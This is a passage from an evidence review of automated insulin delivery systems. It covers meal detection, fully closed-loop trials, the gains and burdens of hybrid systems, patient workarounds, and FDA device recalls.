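The controller can try to catch up by giving more insulin than the meal needs. If lunch needs 6 units and the controller gives 8, the extra 2 units will lower glucose by 100 mg/dL in someone with a correction factor of 50. Much of that fall comes later in the afternoon, when lunch is no longer raising glucose. The controller therefore has to give large doses when glucose starts to rise and reduce them quickly as it levels out. Marc Breton of the University of Virginia suggested this approach at a conference in March 2026, according to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026).

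The open-source OpenAPS algorithm does something similar with "supermicroboluses." Lal and colleagues explain that it gives small boluses early in a glucose rise and reduces basal insulin to compensate. This delivers insulin earlier, and raises the total less than adding the boluses to the usual basal rate would.

Commercial hybrid systems can handle small unannounced meals. *The CRUMB study* tested unannounced breakfasts containing 30 grams of carbohydrate in 20 children and teenagers who used either the MiniMed 780G or Tandem's t:slim X2. Both systems eventually brought glucose back to its starting level, and glucose peaked lower with the 780G. But 30 grams is a light breakfast, and a plate of pasta can easily contain three times as much.

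### Recognizing a meal

*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of algorithms that detect or compensate for unannounced meals. The simplest detectors use rules. One compares several measures, such as how fast glucose is rising and whether the rise is speeding up, with thresholds set for each person. It detects a meal if most of the measures exceed their thresholds within five minutes.

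Other detectors forecast what glucose would do if the user ate nothing. If readings stay above the forecast, the algorithm infers a meal and estimates the carbohydrate from the size of the gap. A third group is trained on past records to recognize meals, sometimes using heart rate or skin temperature as well.

The median algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were real meals. For someone who eats four times a day, that means about one missed meal every two days and one false alarm every four days. These figures are rough because the two medians come from different sets of studies and many of the patients were simulated.

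If the algorithm misses a meal, the user has high glucose for a few hours, while a false alarm can lead it to give insulin when the user hasn't eaten. Faster detection often brings more false alarms, because the algorithm has less time to distinguish a meal from sensor noise. One design in the review addresses this by estimating the probability that something has disturbed the user's glucose, then giving an early dose scaled to that probability and to the user's daily insulin.

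MiniMed, the diabetes company that Medtronic spun off, uses a longer forecast in its experimental Vivera algorithm. Vivera estimates how much carbohydrate the insulin has not yet covered, then looks for the largest bolus that keeps a four-hour glucose forecast near the target. Most of the insulin's effect occurs within four hours, so this check can catch a late low that a 30-minute forecast would miss.

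Even a perfect glucose-based detector has to wait for glucose to rise. To dose earlier, a controller needs some other sign of a meal, such as the user's habits. In one study that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, neural networks learned mealtimes from the insulin pump records of 82 people. They predicted 97.7% of meals, with about one false prediction every four days. But a controller that doses before a predicted lunch will give unneeded insulin if the user skips the meal, so the early dose has to be small.

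In another study, a system recognized eating from wrist movements within five or six seconds. That solves most of the timing problem, but it is hard to tell from hand movements whether the food is salad or rice.

### Faster insulin, glucagon and other drugs

Faster insulin would shorten the delay for every kind of controller. Researchers at Cambridge used ultra-rapid insulins in their trials of unannounced meals. Gregory Forlenza of the University of Colorado still considers current insulins too slow to eliminate the need for dosing before meals, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D*.

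Adding a second hormone, glucagon, would address the other half of the problem, that a controller can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Glucagon raises glucose by making the liver release its stores. With both hormones, the controller can dose more aggressively for a meal and give glucagon if glucose then falls too far. A two-hormone system was the last step on the JDRF's 2009 roadmap. Researchers have tested such systems in people living at home, including in a 2017 randomized crossover trial against ordinary pump treatment and a later study of the iLet with and without a form of glucagon.

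Adding glucagon gives the user a second drug to refill and a second delivery line that can block. Aggressive insulin dosing is also safe only while the glucagon works. If the glucagon runs out an hour after a large automatic dose, the user could be worse off than with a cautious insulin-only system.

Some drugs slow the emptying of the stomach, so glucose rises more gradually after a meal and insulin, which acts slowly, has more time to work. They include GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class that contains several weight-loss drugs, and pramlintide, a copy of the pancreatic hormone amylin. Rayhan Lal, a Stanford endocrinologist with type 1 diabetes, takes a GLP-1 drug and uses an open-source system. He reports 82% time in range over three to four years without meal boluses. He is an expert on these systems, so his result probably shows what is possible more than what is typical.

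GLP-1 drugs can cause stomach and bowel problems. SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, can raise the risk of ketoacidosis in type 1 diabetes, although Bellini notes that sensors that measure ketones as well as glucose may revive interest in them. Hillis (2026) reports in *CamAPS Liberty®* that a Canadian trial is testing whether the GLP-1 drug tirzepatide can reduce the rise in glucose after meals enough for a fully closed loop to run continuously.

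### A rough meal size instead of a carbohydrate count

The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, requires the user to announce each meal but not to count carbohydrates. The user only tells the system whether the meal is about the usual size, larger or smaller. The controller learns how much insulin that person's "usual" lunch needs.

In a 13-week randomized trial, 219 people with type 1 diabetes used the iLet and 107 stayed on their usual insulin treatment with a CGM. Average A1C fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the usual-treatment group. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* reports 17.7 severe lows per 100 patient-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual treatment. That is about ten events in the iLet group and about three in the other, too few to show whether the iLet raised the risk.

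*Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* isolates the effect of announcing meals roughly, which the iLet trial doesn't do because it compared a whole system with a mixture of other treatments. In this Swiss crossover trial, 46 people aged 12 to 20 used the same controller, CamAPS FX, for three months with carbohydrate counts and three months with a few preset meal sizes, in random order. Time in range was 70.7% with counting and 69.9% with preset sizes. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points in favor of counting (95% confidence interval from 2.4 points worse to 1.1 points better with preset sizes).

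A rough announcement still gives the controller the timing of the meal, which is the information it most lacks. SMASH suggests that an exact carbohydrate count adds little more, at least for this controller and age group.

### Dropping the announcement

The clearest test of removing meal announcements altogether is CLOSE IT, a randomized trial in adults with type 1 diabetes. *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. All participants first used the open-source AndroidAPS with announcements for 12 weeks. Then 36 people were randomly assigned to stop announcing meals and 37 to continue, for another 12 weeks.

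In the last two weeks, the group that had stopped spent 66% of the time in range and the other group 69%. After adjusting for each person's starting point, the difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better for the group that had stopped.

This met the trial's test for non-inferiority, which means the researchers could rule out a loss larger than a margin they had set in advance, not that the two methods are equal. A loss of 6.2 points would be an hour and a half a day, which some users would mind. Participants also knew which group they were in and could have changed what they ate, but carbohydrate intake did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial had also excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, whose meals are the easiest for a controller to handle.

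MiniMed's Vivera study found a larger drawback. In the study, 24 adults with type 1 diabetes went through three phases in a fixed order. Bellini, summarizing the trial paper that Tirosh and colleagues published in October 2026, says each phase lasted three weeks. Close Concerns' account of the conference presentation gives the same length, after a four-week run-in on the 780G. MedTech Dive, however, described the first two phases as lasting 30 days each.

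| Vivera phase | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Users announce every meal | 82.3% |
| Users announce no meals | 73.8% |
| Users announce when they like | 76.7% |

Without announcements, these users spent about two hours less in range each day. Glucose was below 54 mg/dL at most 0.3% of the time in all three phases, so the controller doesn't seem to have compensated for starting late by overdosing. In an early report on 14 of the adults, time in range improved during the three weeks without announcements as the algorithm adapted, so a longer phase might have shown a smaller drop.

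Vivera still kept glucose in range for longer without meal announcements than AndroidAPS did in CLOSE IT. Time in range fell further with Vivera because the participants, who entered the study with an average A1C of 6.9%, were evidently good at dosing for meals. Someone who forgets half their boluses gives a hybrid system much less help, so their time in range would fall less if they stopped announcing meals altogether.

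A University of Virginia study tested AIDANET, a controller with a small neural network and a meal detector, on 34 adults and adolescents. After five supervised days in a hotel, they spent one week on AIDANET without meal boluses and one on their usual hybrid system. Average glucose was no more than 10 mg/dL higher with AIDANET than with the usual system, which was within the margin the researchers had set in advance. People who started with an A1C of 8% or more gained the most time in range. But one week is a short test, especially just after a supervised stay.

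### Trials against ordinary treatment

Researchers at Cambridge tested a fully closed-loop app, CamAPS HX, in people who were struggling to control their glucose. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* describes the CLEAR trial, in which 26 adults with type 1 diabetes and an A1C of at least 8% spent eight weeks on the app and eight weeks on their usual pump with a glucose sensor, in random order. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a similar trial with 24 people aged 13 to 19. The app improved glucose control compared with a pump that had no automation, but time in range stayed below the usual goal of 70%. Neither trial shows whether a hybrid system would have helped the same people more.

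The group also ran two crossover trials in type 2 diabetes. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) compared eight weeks on the app with eight weeks of standard insulin treatment. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes the other trial, which used 20-day periods in people on dialysis.

Insulet, the maker of Omnipod, is also starting with type 2 diabetes. Many people with the disease still make some of their own insulin, which reduces the harm from a late dose. In Insulet's 24-person feasibility study, median time below range was 0.14%, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. MedTech Dive reports a 24% improvement in time in range over standard injections, but it is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. The table gives the comparison figure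 both ways.

| Trial in type 2 diabetes | Participants | Fully closed loop | Comparison treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, standard insulin | 26 | 66% in range | 32% |
| Cambridge, dialysis | 26 | 53% in range | 38% |
| Insulet feasibility study | 24 | 68% in range | 44% or 55% |

These gains are much larger than any loss in CLOSE IT or the Vivera study, but they aren't directly comparable, because the comparison group in both Cambridge trials wore a sensor whose readings they couldn't see. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing the sensor readings rather than from automated dosing.

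Larger trials with stronger comparisons are now under way. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes COYOTE, a trial designed to assign 244 adults with type 2 diabetes to CamAPS HX or to standard insulin with a visible CGM for 26 weeks. Insulet enrolled the first participant in its randomized trial, EVOLVE, in May 2026. The company plans to include up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes at up to 40 US sites, file with the FDA in 2027 and launch the system in 2028.

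### What is on sale

The system now on sale in Europe is CamAPS Liberty, an optional mode in the CamAPS FX app. CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced the European approval on January 8. Almost 1,200 selected users tried the feature from May onward. mylife Diabetes Care, which sells the matching pump, says the commercial launch began on September 1 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The company planned to launch in New Zealand, Australia and Italy by the end of October.

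The schedule lists no date for the United States. The FDA authorized CamAPS FX in May 2024, as the University of Cambridge reported, but neither company has announced US clearance for Liberty. MiniMed began enrolling people in a US pivotal trial of Vivera in February 2026 and was about halfway to its target in June. Tandem is developing a system with the University of Virginia and planned to start its pivotal trial in 2026.

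Users switch Liberty on in the app's settings and watch a training video the first time. The companies advise against it in pregnancy and for children under 13, because nobody has tested it in those groups. Liberty has no time limit, but Hillis, writing for the charity Breakthrough T1D, argues that constant use needs more trial evidence.

If the user turns off automatic mode, the pump returns to its programmed basal rate, which does not cover meals. mylife Diabetes Care's *Step by Step Guide* tells users to resume giving meal boluses until automatic mode is back on. Someone who has not estimated carbohydrates for six months would have to start again at the next meal.

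### Who may still give a dose

Makers have made different choices about whether users may dose for meals themselves. Insulet's system is designed to need no user boluses, and it works out its own starting settings so that a doctor doesn't have to program them. MiniMed lets users decide at each meal whether to announce it. CamDiab lets people switch between hybrid and fully closed modes, and users of its Liberty system can still give a bolus. Candice Ward, CamDiab's training manager, told MedTech Dive that the company didn't want to force people who dose well to change how they do it.

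Keeping the option to announce meals usually improves glucose control. Vivera users did slightly better when they could announce meals at will, and in the early group of 14 they gave about two boluses a day instead of four. In a six-person AIDANET pilot, a simplified bolus raised time in range from 67.7% to 70.5%, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. The difference is small and the pilot was tiny, but it makes sense that a controller does better with information it can't get from the sensor.

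The option also brings back the risk that a late bolus will stack on insulin the controller has already given. Liberty reduces insulin delivery when it calculates that enough insulin is active, and the guide suggests users check the insulin on board before taking a bolus. Removing user boluses would prevent this mistake but would leave the user with fewer ways to help when the controller is slow.

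### What counts as fully closed

Lal calls the name "fully closed loop" a misnomer. He told MedTech Dive that he doesn't announce meals to his own system but still has to tell it before he goes for a run, because exercise suddenly makes insulin act more strongly. Illness can also change how much insulin someone needs. Lal and colleagues prefer "AID without meal announcement" for such systems. They reserve "fully closed loop" for a system that users can set up every few days and otherwise ignore, except when equipment occasionally fails.

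His objection matters in practice because a person who no longer thinks about meals may also forget to announce exercise, which happens less often. Exercise soon after an automatic meal dose is especially risky because it strengthens the effect of insulin already in the body.

In October 2026, Marks and colleagues published a consensus roadmap that defines fully closed-loop systems by their results. Brynn Marks works for Breakthrough T1D, the new name of the JDRF, whose first roadmap had listed steps in automation. As Bellini describes it, the new one accepts any technology, including AI, extra hormones or added drugs, provided the system works without mandatory announcements of meals or activity. It sorts systems by time in tight range:

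| Class | Time at 70–140 mg/dL | Exercise test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 50% | No |
| 2 | Over 70% | No |
| 1 | Over 90% | No |
| 1a | Over 90% | Yes |

Every class also requires that users spend less than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL. Class 3 corresponds to about 70% in the ordinary range, so AndroidAPS, at 66% in CLOSE IT, would probably have failed, and Vivera, at 73.8%, might have passed. Current systems are far from meeting Class 2. Close Concerns reports that even 780G users on the recommended settings, who can announce their meals, average 57% in the tight range. Class 1 requires glucose levels close to those of people without diabetes.

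The exercise test for class 1a is 30 minutes of moderate activity with no time below 54 mg/dL. Marks calls it somewhat aspirational, which is why only the top class requires it, according to HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026). The test is still fairly gentle, because participants must start in the tight range after two hours without carbohydrate, so they have little insulin on board. A bike ride 45 minutes after lunch would be harder and closer to what Lal worries about.

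The roadmap gives equal weight to what users report. Trials must enroll representative groups and show that the system meaningfully improves diabetes distress and quality of life in people who started with poor scores, without worsening either in people who were doing well. This should stop a company from qualifying a system with a trial of highly engaged volunteers on low-carbohydrate diets. The roadmap also allows for people who may still want to bolus for meals, as HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) notes, so a system that lets its user give a dose can still qualify as fully closed.

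## What do patients gain, and what work is left to them?

Most people on automated insulin delivery use a hybrid system and still dose for meals themselves. In trials, these systems gave people with type 1 diabetes about two and a half more hours a day in the target glucose range than injections or pumps without automation did. It is less clear that they prevent severe lows. Users no longer have to adjust their basal insulin, but they do have to look after a sensor, a pump and a controller. In one clinic, a third of the people who tried the 670G's Auto Mode had given it up a year later.

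### Gains in the trials

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) ran the six-month trial that supported Control-IQ's first clearance. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the controller and stayed at 59% with a pump and sensor alone. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day.

Nearly all of the gain came from less time above 180 mg/dL. Time below 70 fell by only 13 minutes a day, partly because the control group spent only about half an hour a day there. Some pumps on sale could suspend insulin before a low, but the control group's couldn't. The reduction would probably have been even smaller in a comparison with pumps that had this feature.

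The controller helped most while its users slept. At 5 a.m., the median user's glucose was in range 89% of the time, compared with 62% in the control group. People rarely eat at that hour, and Control-IQ aims for lower glucose in the second half of the night.

Pooled trials show gains of similar size in children. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 trials, and *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined three in children under seven. The largest randomized trial in type 2 diabetes, *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025), tested Control-IQ+ for 13 weeks. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026)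 pooled it with eight others, including trials of fully closed loops.

| Participants | Evidence | Gain in time in range | Difference in A1C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, aged 14 to 71 | 1 trial, 168 people | 11 points | −0.33 points |
| Type 1, children and adolescents | 11 trials, 901 people | 11.5 points | −0.41 points |
| Type 1, under seven | 3 trials, 274 people | 10 points | −0.51 points |
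| Type 2, adults | 1 trial, 319 people | 14 points | −0.6 points |
| Type 2, adults, pooled | 9 trials, 714 people | 18 points | −1.0 points (3 trials) |

In the 11 pediatric trials, time in range rose by 19.7 percentage points at night and 8.5 during the day. If night means midnight to 6 a.m., that is about 70 extra minutes in range at night and 90 during the day. The daytime total is larger because there are three times as many daytime hours.

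These gains still leave many people short of the usual goal of 70% time in range. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2025) reports that time in range at the end of trials averaged 70.8% in adults and 64.1% in younger people, who were therefore out of range for almost nine hours a day. Only two of the 13 trials in younger people passed 70%.

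The same review is a poor guide to which system is best. The 780G had the highest average among adults and the lowest among younger people, mostly because the trials recruited different people. Adjusting the results for younger people to a starting A1C of 7.5% raised the 780G's average from 59.3% to 65.5%, close to the average for all systems.

Both groups in the type 2 trial had a glucose sensor, so the sensor alone can't explain the result. But 96% of participants had been injecting insulin, and those on automated delivery also got a pump, which may have helped by itself. Only one trial in the type 2 pool compared automated delivery with an ordinary pump. It also found a gain of about 14 points, which is limited evidence that the controller matters more than the pump.

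Participants on automated delivery gained 2.4 kg, compared with 0.9 kg in the control group, even though they used less insulin. A commentary in ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) suggests that they may have relaxed their diets or lost less glucose in their urine. The weight gain is a drawback because many patients with type 2 diabetes are trying to lose weight.

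### Severe lows

The trials provide much less evidence about severe lows. Nobody in either group of the Control-IQ trial had one. In four pediatric trials with 508 participants, the risk was 1.7 times as high with automated delivery as without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 4.60, so the true risk with automated delivery could be lower or several times higher.

Patient registries cover more people. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, 2024) studied people aged 2 to 20 with type 1 diabetes and found no significant effect of hybrid systems on the rate of severe hypoglycemia. Users had a lower risk of hypoglycemic coma but a higher risk of ketoacidosis.

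Severe lows probably persist partly because the user still gives the largest doses. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* examined data from more than 8,600 users of the hybrid app CamAPS FX. Seven of the 11 recorded severe lows appeared to involve users giving themselves too large a bolus.

The total of 11 severe lows is too small to believe. Over 500,000 days of use, that is about 0.8 per 100 patient-years, less than a twentieth of the rate in the Loop study. Most events were probably never reported to the researchers.

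### Results in everyday use

Results outside trials look at least as good, but they often leave out people who stopped using the system. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, more than 9,000 users gained over 10 percentage points of time in range within two weeks and kept the gain for a year. The median user had the closed loop on 94% of the time. But the analysis included only people with 12 consecutive months of use, so it left out anyone who quit sooner.

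*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a pilot by England's National Health Service in adults whose A1C was above about 8.6%. Their time in range rose by 28.5 percentage points, or almost seven hours a day. The result is a before-and-after comparison, and people who start with very high glucose often improve somewhat anyway, but that is unlikely to explain most of a gain this large.

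It also fits a pattern in the type 2 trials, where time in range improved by about 10 more percentage points for each additional point of starting A1C. People with poor glucose control seem to gain the most.

### Who was missing from the trials

Few such people took part in the Control-IQ trial. Only seven of its 168 participants started with an A1C of 9% or more. About 89% were White, 93% had private insurance, and 61% of those who gave their income lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year. The benefit was similar across income and education groups, but only 12 participants reported a household income below $50,000.

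Later trials in type 1 diabetes were not much more diverse. In the pediatric trials that reported race, 82% of participants were White. In a recent 780G trial, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System*, 85% of children and 95% of adults were White. The review of 37 trials also excluded studies of pregnant women, people in hospital, and people with kidney failure, liver failure or highly unstable diabetes.

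The type 2 trials enrolled a more diverse group of patients. About 30% of participants in the Control-IQ+ trial came from racial or ethnic minorities, and a third were 65 or older. In an uncontrolled trial of Omnipod 5, 24% of the 305 adults were Black and 22% were Hispanic, according to Healio's *Automated insulin delivery lowers HbA1c, improves time in range* (2025). But the Control-IQ+ trial excluded anyone taking corticosteroids, which raise glucose, or sulfonylureas, which lower it, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Automated insulin delivery improves glycemic control over continuous glucose monitoring*. Both types of drug are common and would make glucose harder for the controller to manage.

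### Why people gave up the 670G

Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 who started the 670G at a Stanford clinic. At least 22 had stopped using Auto Mode by three months, and 26 had stopped by 12 months. Sixteen of the 26 blamed sensor problems. Three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low blood sugar, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports.

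Younger users were more likely to stop. Cari Berget and colleagues in Colorado followed 92 children and young adults with an average age of 16. By six months, 28 of them (30%) had given up Auto Mode, according to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019). Twenty-one of the 28 had also stopped wearing a glucose sensor, so the sensor may have been the main obstacle for them. Berget reported in a later conference abstract that 49% had stopped by 12 months.

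Two accounts of the same Boston study give different counts of the young patients who stopped. The Endocrine Society's press release gives 16 of 83 (19%) within months, but Medicine Matters' *Real-world data highlight closed-loop frustrations for youth users* (2019) reported nearly two in five from the presentation of the research. The two accounts may define stopping differently. Gregory Goodwin, who co-led the study, said the main complaints were the number of calibrations and the pump repeatedly forcing users out of Auto Mode. He called the technology demanding and said it needed "a technically sophisticated patient or parent."

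The safeguards caused much of this work. A fingerstick request or forced exit from automated mode is sensible once a month, but one every night is exhausting.

Age and training also made a difference. In a study of 276 users reported by the limbic, people aged 60 or over used automation 85% of the time and kept this up for a year, while use among people under 26 started lower and declined. But *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reports that in a group of children who moved from injections to the 670G, none dropped out, and they used Auto Mode 85.6% of the time at one year. Their clinic selected the participants and introduced the system in stages, starting with a week on the sensor alone. The researchers couldn't tell which of these steps had helped.

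### What newer systems fixed

*Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, the first large report on the 780G, found that 4,120 users spent an average of 94% of the time in automatic mode. They left it only 0.9 times a week, and the system caused fewer than half of those exits. They still did 3.4 fingersticks a day, which suggests that forced exits and alarms did more than fingersticks to make people give up the 670G. The comparison is rough because the two systems had different users.

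Other manufacturers removed most of the fingersticks too. The median Control-IQ user in the 2019 trial did about one every five days. In a more recent study of young people, *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, four of 80 stopped using the device within six months, compared with 28 of 92 in Berget's study. The newer group started with better glucose control (an average A1C of 7.4% rather than nearly 9%), so the difference can't all be due to the device.

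### The work that remains

A hybrid controller can adjust insulin about 105,000 times a year. A user who eats three meals a day gives only about 1,100 meal doses a year, but these are the largest and the most likely to cause trouble.

Working out the dose has become easier for some users. Most participants in the Control-IQ+ type 2 trial took a fixed dose at meals, with small adjustments for carbohydrate, according to U.S. Medicine's *Study Finds Beneficial AID Use Beyond Type 1 Diabetes*. They still had to remember to dose, but their A1C fell about as much as that of participants who matched each dose to the carbohydrate in the meal.

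Users also have to maintain the equipment. They replace the infusion set every few days and the sensor every week or two, and they keep the devices charged, supplied and connected. Closed-loop users in the Control-IQ trial reported 137 device problems over 20,286 days, or about one per person every five months. They made 68 unscheduled clinic visits, mostly for supplies or device problems. The control group, which was half the size, made 13. Some of the extra visits happened only because the device was experimental.

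A blocked or detached infusion set is the fault that most needs a person to step in. Pump users have no long-acting insulin, so ketones can start to build up within hours. The controller responds to rising glucose by pumping more insulin into the same faulty set. The user has to suspect the set, check for ketones, fit a new set and often inject insulin by hand. A failed infusion set caused the only case of ketoacidosis in the Control-IQ trial. DZD, a German diabetes research center, advises users of hybrid systems to monitor ketones closely when they might be at risk.

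Users also still have to prepare the controller for exercise and, when they are ill, judge whether it is keeping up.

The ACP commentary concludes that automated delivery tolerates less exact dosing than an ordinary pump but still requires patients to pay attention and solve problems. Nobody knows how much training this takes, at least for type 2 diabetes. Baranwal points out in *Automated insulin delivery enhances blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes* that the Control-IQ+ trial did not collect data on training time.

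### Getting around the controller

Some users who find the controller too slow enter the "fake carbs" that ADCES warns against. Suppose someone whose glucose is 250 mg/dL an hour after dinner enters 20 grams of imaginary carbohydrate. With a ratio of one unit per 10 grams, the pump gives 2 units of insulin. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, that will eventually lower glucose by 100 mg/dL, in addition to the effects of the dinner dose and the controller's own adjustments.

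The trick also adds less than 2 units of insulin overall, because the controller counts the 2 units as insulin on board and gives less of its own. On Control-IQ, it starts the one-hour wait before the next automatic correction. It is hard to measure how many people do this, because an invented snack looks like a real one in the pump's records.

Other users get more insulin through the settings. People in the 780G report chose the lowest available target, 100 mg/dL, about half the time, and about 90% of the time they set the pump to assume that insulin lasts three hours or less. Some of them were probably following their clinic's advice. Some CamAPS FX users instead raised their targets. Targets above 120 mg/dL were associated with less than the recommended 70% of time in range.

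The simplest way around the controller is to switch it off. The 780G users did so about once every two weeks on average.

### Sleep, worry and trust

According to the review *Closed-loop therapy*, closed-loop systems reduce fear of low blood sugar and the burden of managing diabetes, and may improve sleep. These benefits are most plausible at night, when the controller helps most and the user has the least to do. In interviews described in *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People*, parents said they were more willing to let a child go on a school trip or a sleepover.

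The evidence does not fully support this claim. Only two of the 11 trials in the pediatric review reported quality of life, and patients who worked on the review pointed out that the effects on sleep, diabetes distress and burnout remained unclear. In type 2 diabetes, six of the nine pooled trials used questionnaires, and users generally rated their sleep and the burden of diabetes the same or better, though one trial found more fear of low blood sugar.

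Better glucose control does not always relieve the worry and distress of living with diabetes. In Berget's study, time in range rose by six percentage points over six months, but scores for fear of lows and diabetes distress did not change. By then, many participants were using Auto Mode only half the time, so the study tested the 670G as teenagers used it rather than automation at its best.

For some users, automation replaced one kind of burden with another. People quoted in *Closed-loop systems*, a review of lived experience, complained of alarms that interrupted their sleep and social lives, sometimes triggered by sensor errors. They disliked wearing and carrying several devices, and some had expected the algorithm to learn faster than it did. A parent who used to get up at 2 a.m. to check a child's glucose may now be woken because a sensor has lost its signal, and gains only if the alarms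 are less frequent than the old checks.

Expectations also affect whether people keep trusting the system. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* lists discouragement among the reasons people stop using these systems, for example when their glucose improves less than they had hoped. Someone who expects an artificial pancreas and gets a device that still needs meal doses may be disappointed even if their time in range improves.

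### Managing by hand

Someone who relies on a controller for years may become worse at managing without one. There is little evidence on this, because trials normally measure glucose while the system is working.

The Control-IQ trial accidentally created a chance to test how well people manage their pumps by hand after months of automation. When the investigators paused the software in March 2019, 33 people who had used it for about five months or more went back to manual control for a median of 14 days. But Brown and colleagues included those weeks in the overall results and did not separately report how the 33 had managed.

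Hybrid users still practice meal doses, but they get much less practice at setting a basal rate or responding to glucose that drifts upward overnight. In the CamAPS FX data, six of the 13 cases of ketoacidosis happened while the closed loop was not running. Those numbers are small and don't show that lost skill was to blame, but they do show that users sometimes still need to manage their insulin by hand.

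Losing the ability to manage diabetes manually is a greater concern for children. Many school-age children already handle much of their own diabetes, partly because the adults around them change often and may know little about it. A child who starts automated delivery at three may reach secondary school without ever managing their diabetes manually for a full day. The pooled results in children under seven cover three months of use, which is far too short to show whether this matters.

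### Cost and access

Automated delivery is expensive, and according to the ACP commentary in August 2025, insurance coverage had so far been limited to type 1 diabetes. By October 2026 Bellini was describing automated delivery as the default for people with type 2 diabetes who need insulin. That is where clinical practice is heading, but some insurers may still not pay for it.

Patients who get an automated system may not be able to use it. The psychological review reports that, in a demographically diverse group of adults, 31% of those with an automated system never turned on the closed loop. Problems with reimbursement and supplies are among the reasons people stop using it. If a patient's sensors arrive two weeks late, the system works only as an ordinary pump until they come.

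Early studies also found that people with a higher A1C used the 670G's automation less, perhaps because it added more work to a routine they were already struggling with. The type 2 results suggest that such patients can still be good candidates, since people on fixed meal doses did about as well as those who adjusted for carbohydrate, and the benefit appeared larger in people who started with an A1C above 8%. A clinic that offers automation only to patients who already count carbohydrates well would turn away many of those it could help most.

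## What goes wrong, and who finds out?

Most of the reported harm from automated insulin systems starts in a sensor, a pump, its tubing or a phone app, and very little starts in the controller's calculations. Dosing limits exist mainly to prevent overdoses, yet most of the people hurt by recently recalled devices got too little insulin. Users are often the first to notice a fault. Manufacturers and the FDA then collect reports, but these can't show how common the fault is.

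*Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes in England* gives a rough idea of which problems are most common. In a group of more than 400 adults, clinics recorded 36 adverse events. Nineteen were sensor failures, inaccurate readings or skin reactions, eight were failures of infusion sets or pumps, and four were connection problems. The other five were weight gain and worsening eye disease. Nobody attributed any of them to the controller, but a controller's mistakes are harder to spot than a failed infusion set, which is visible once someone takes it out. The effects of a badly chosen dose look like the blood sugar swings that people with diabetes have anyway.

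The FDA puts a recall in Class I, the most serious type, when continued use of the device may cause serious injury or death. A recall can mean updating the device's software as well as removing the device. The table lists Class I recalls with published injury counts, and none of them began with a fault in the controller.

| Recall began | Fault | What failed | Reported harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
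| Nov 2019 | Medtronic 600-series pumps: ring holding the insulin cartridge breaks | Pump part | 2,175 injuries, 1 death | Inspection by users, later free replacement |
| Nov 2023 | Omnipod 5 Android app: decimal point lost | Interface | 2 injuries | Software update |
| Mar 2024 | Tandem iPhone app: crashes drain the pump's battery | Interface | 224 injuries | Two software updates |
| Oct 2025 | Tandem Mobi: false motor failure | Pump's self-check | 4 serious injuries | Software update |
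| Nov 2025 | Abbott Libre 3: false low readings | Sensor | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths | Free replacement |
| Mar 2026 | Omnipod 5: torn tubing inside the pod | Pump part | 476 serious injuries | Replacement pods |
| May 2026 | Omnipod: torn tubing just above the skin | Pump part | 24 serious injuries | Replacement pods |
| Nov 2026 (announced) | Tandem Mobi: false blockage alarms | Pump's self-check | 1,248 serious injuries | Removal of some pumps, new instructions for the rest |

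### Why an average hides the dangerous readings

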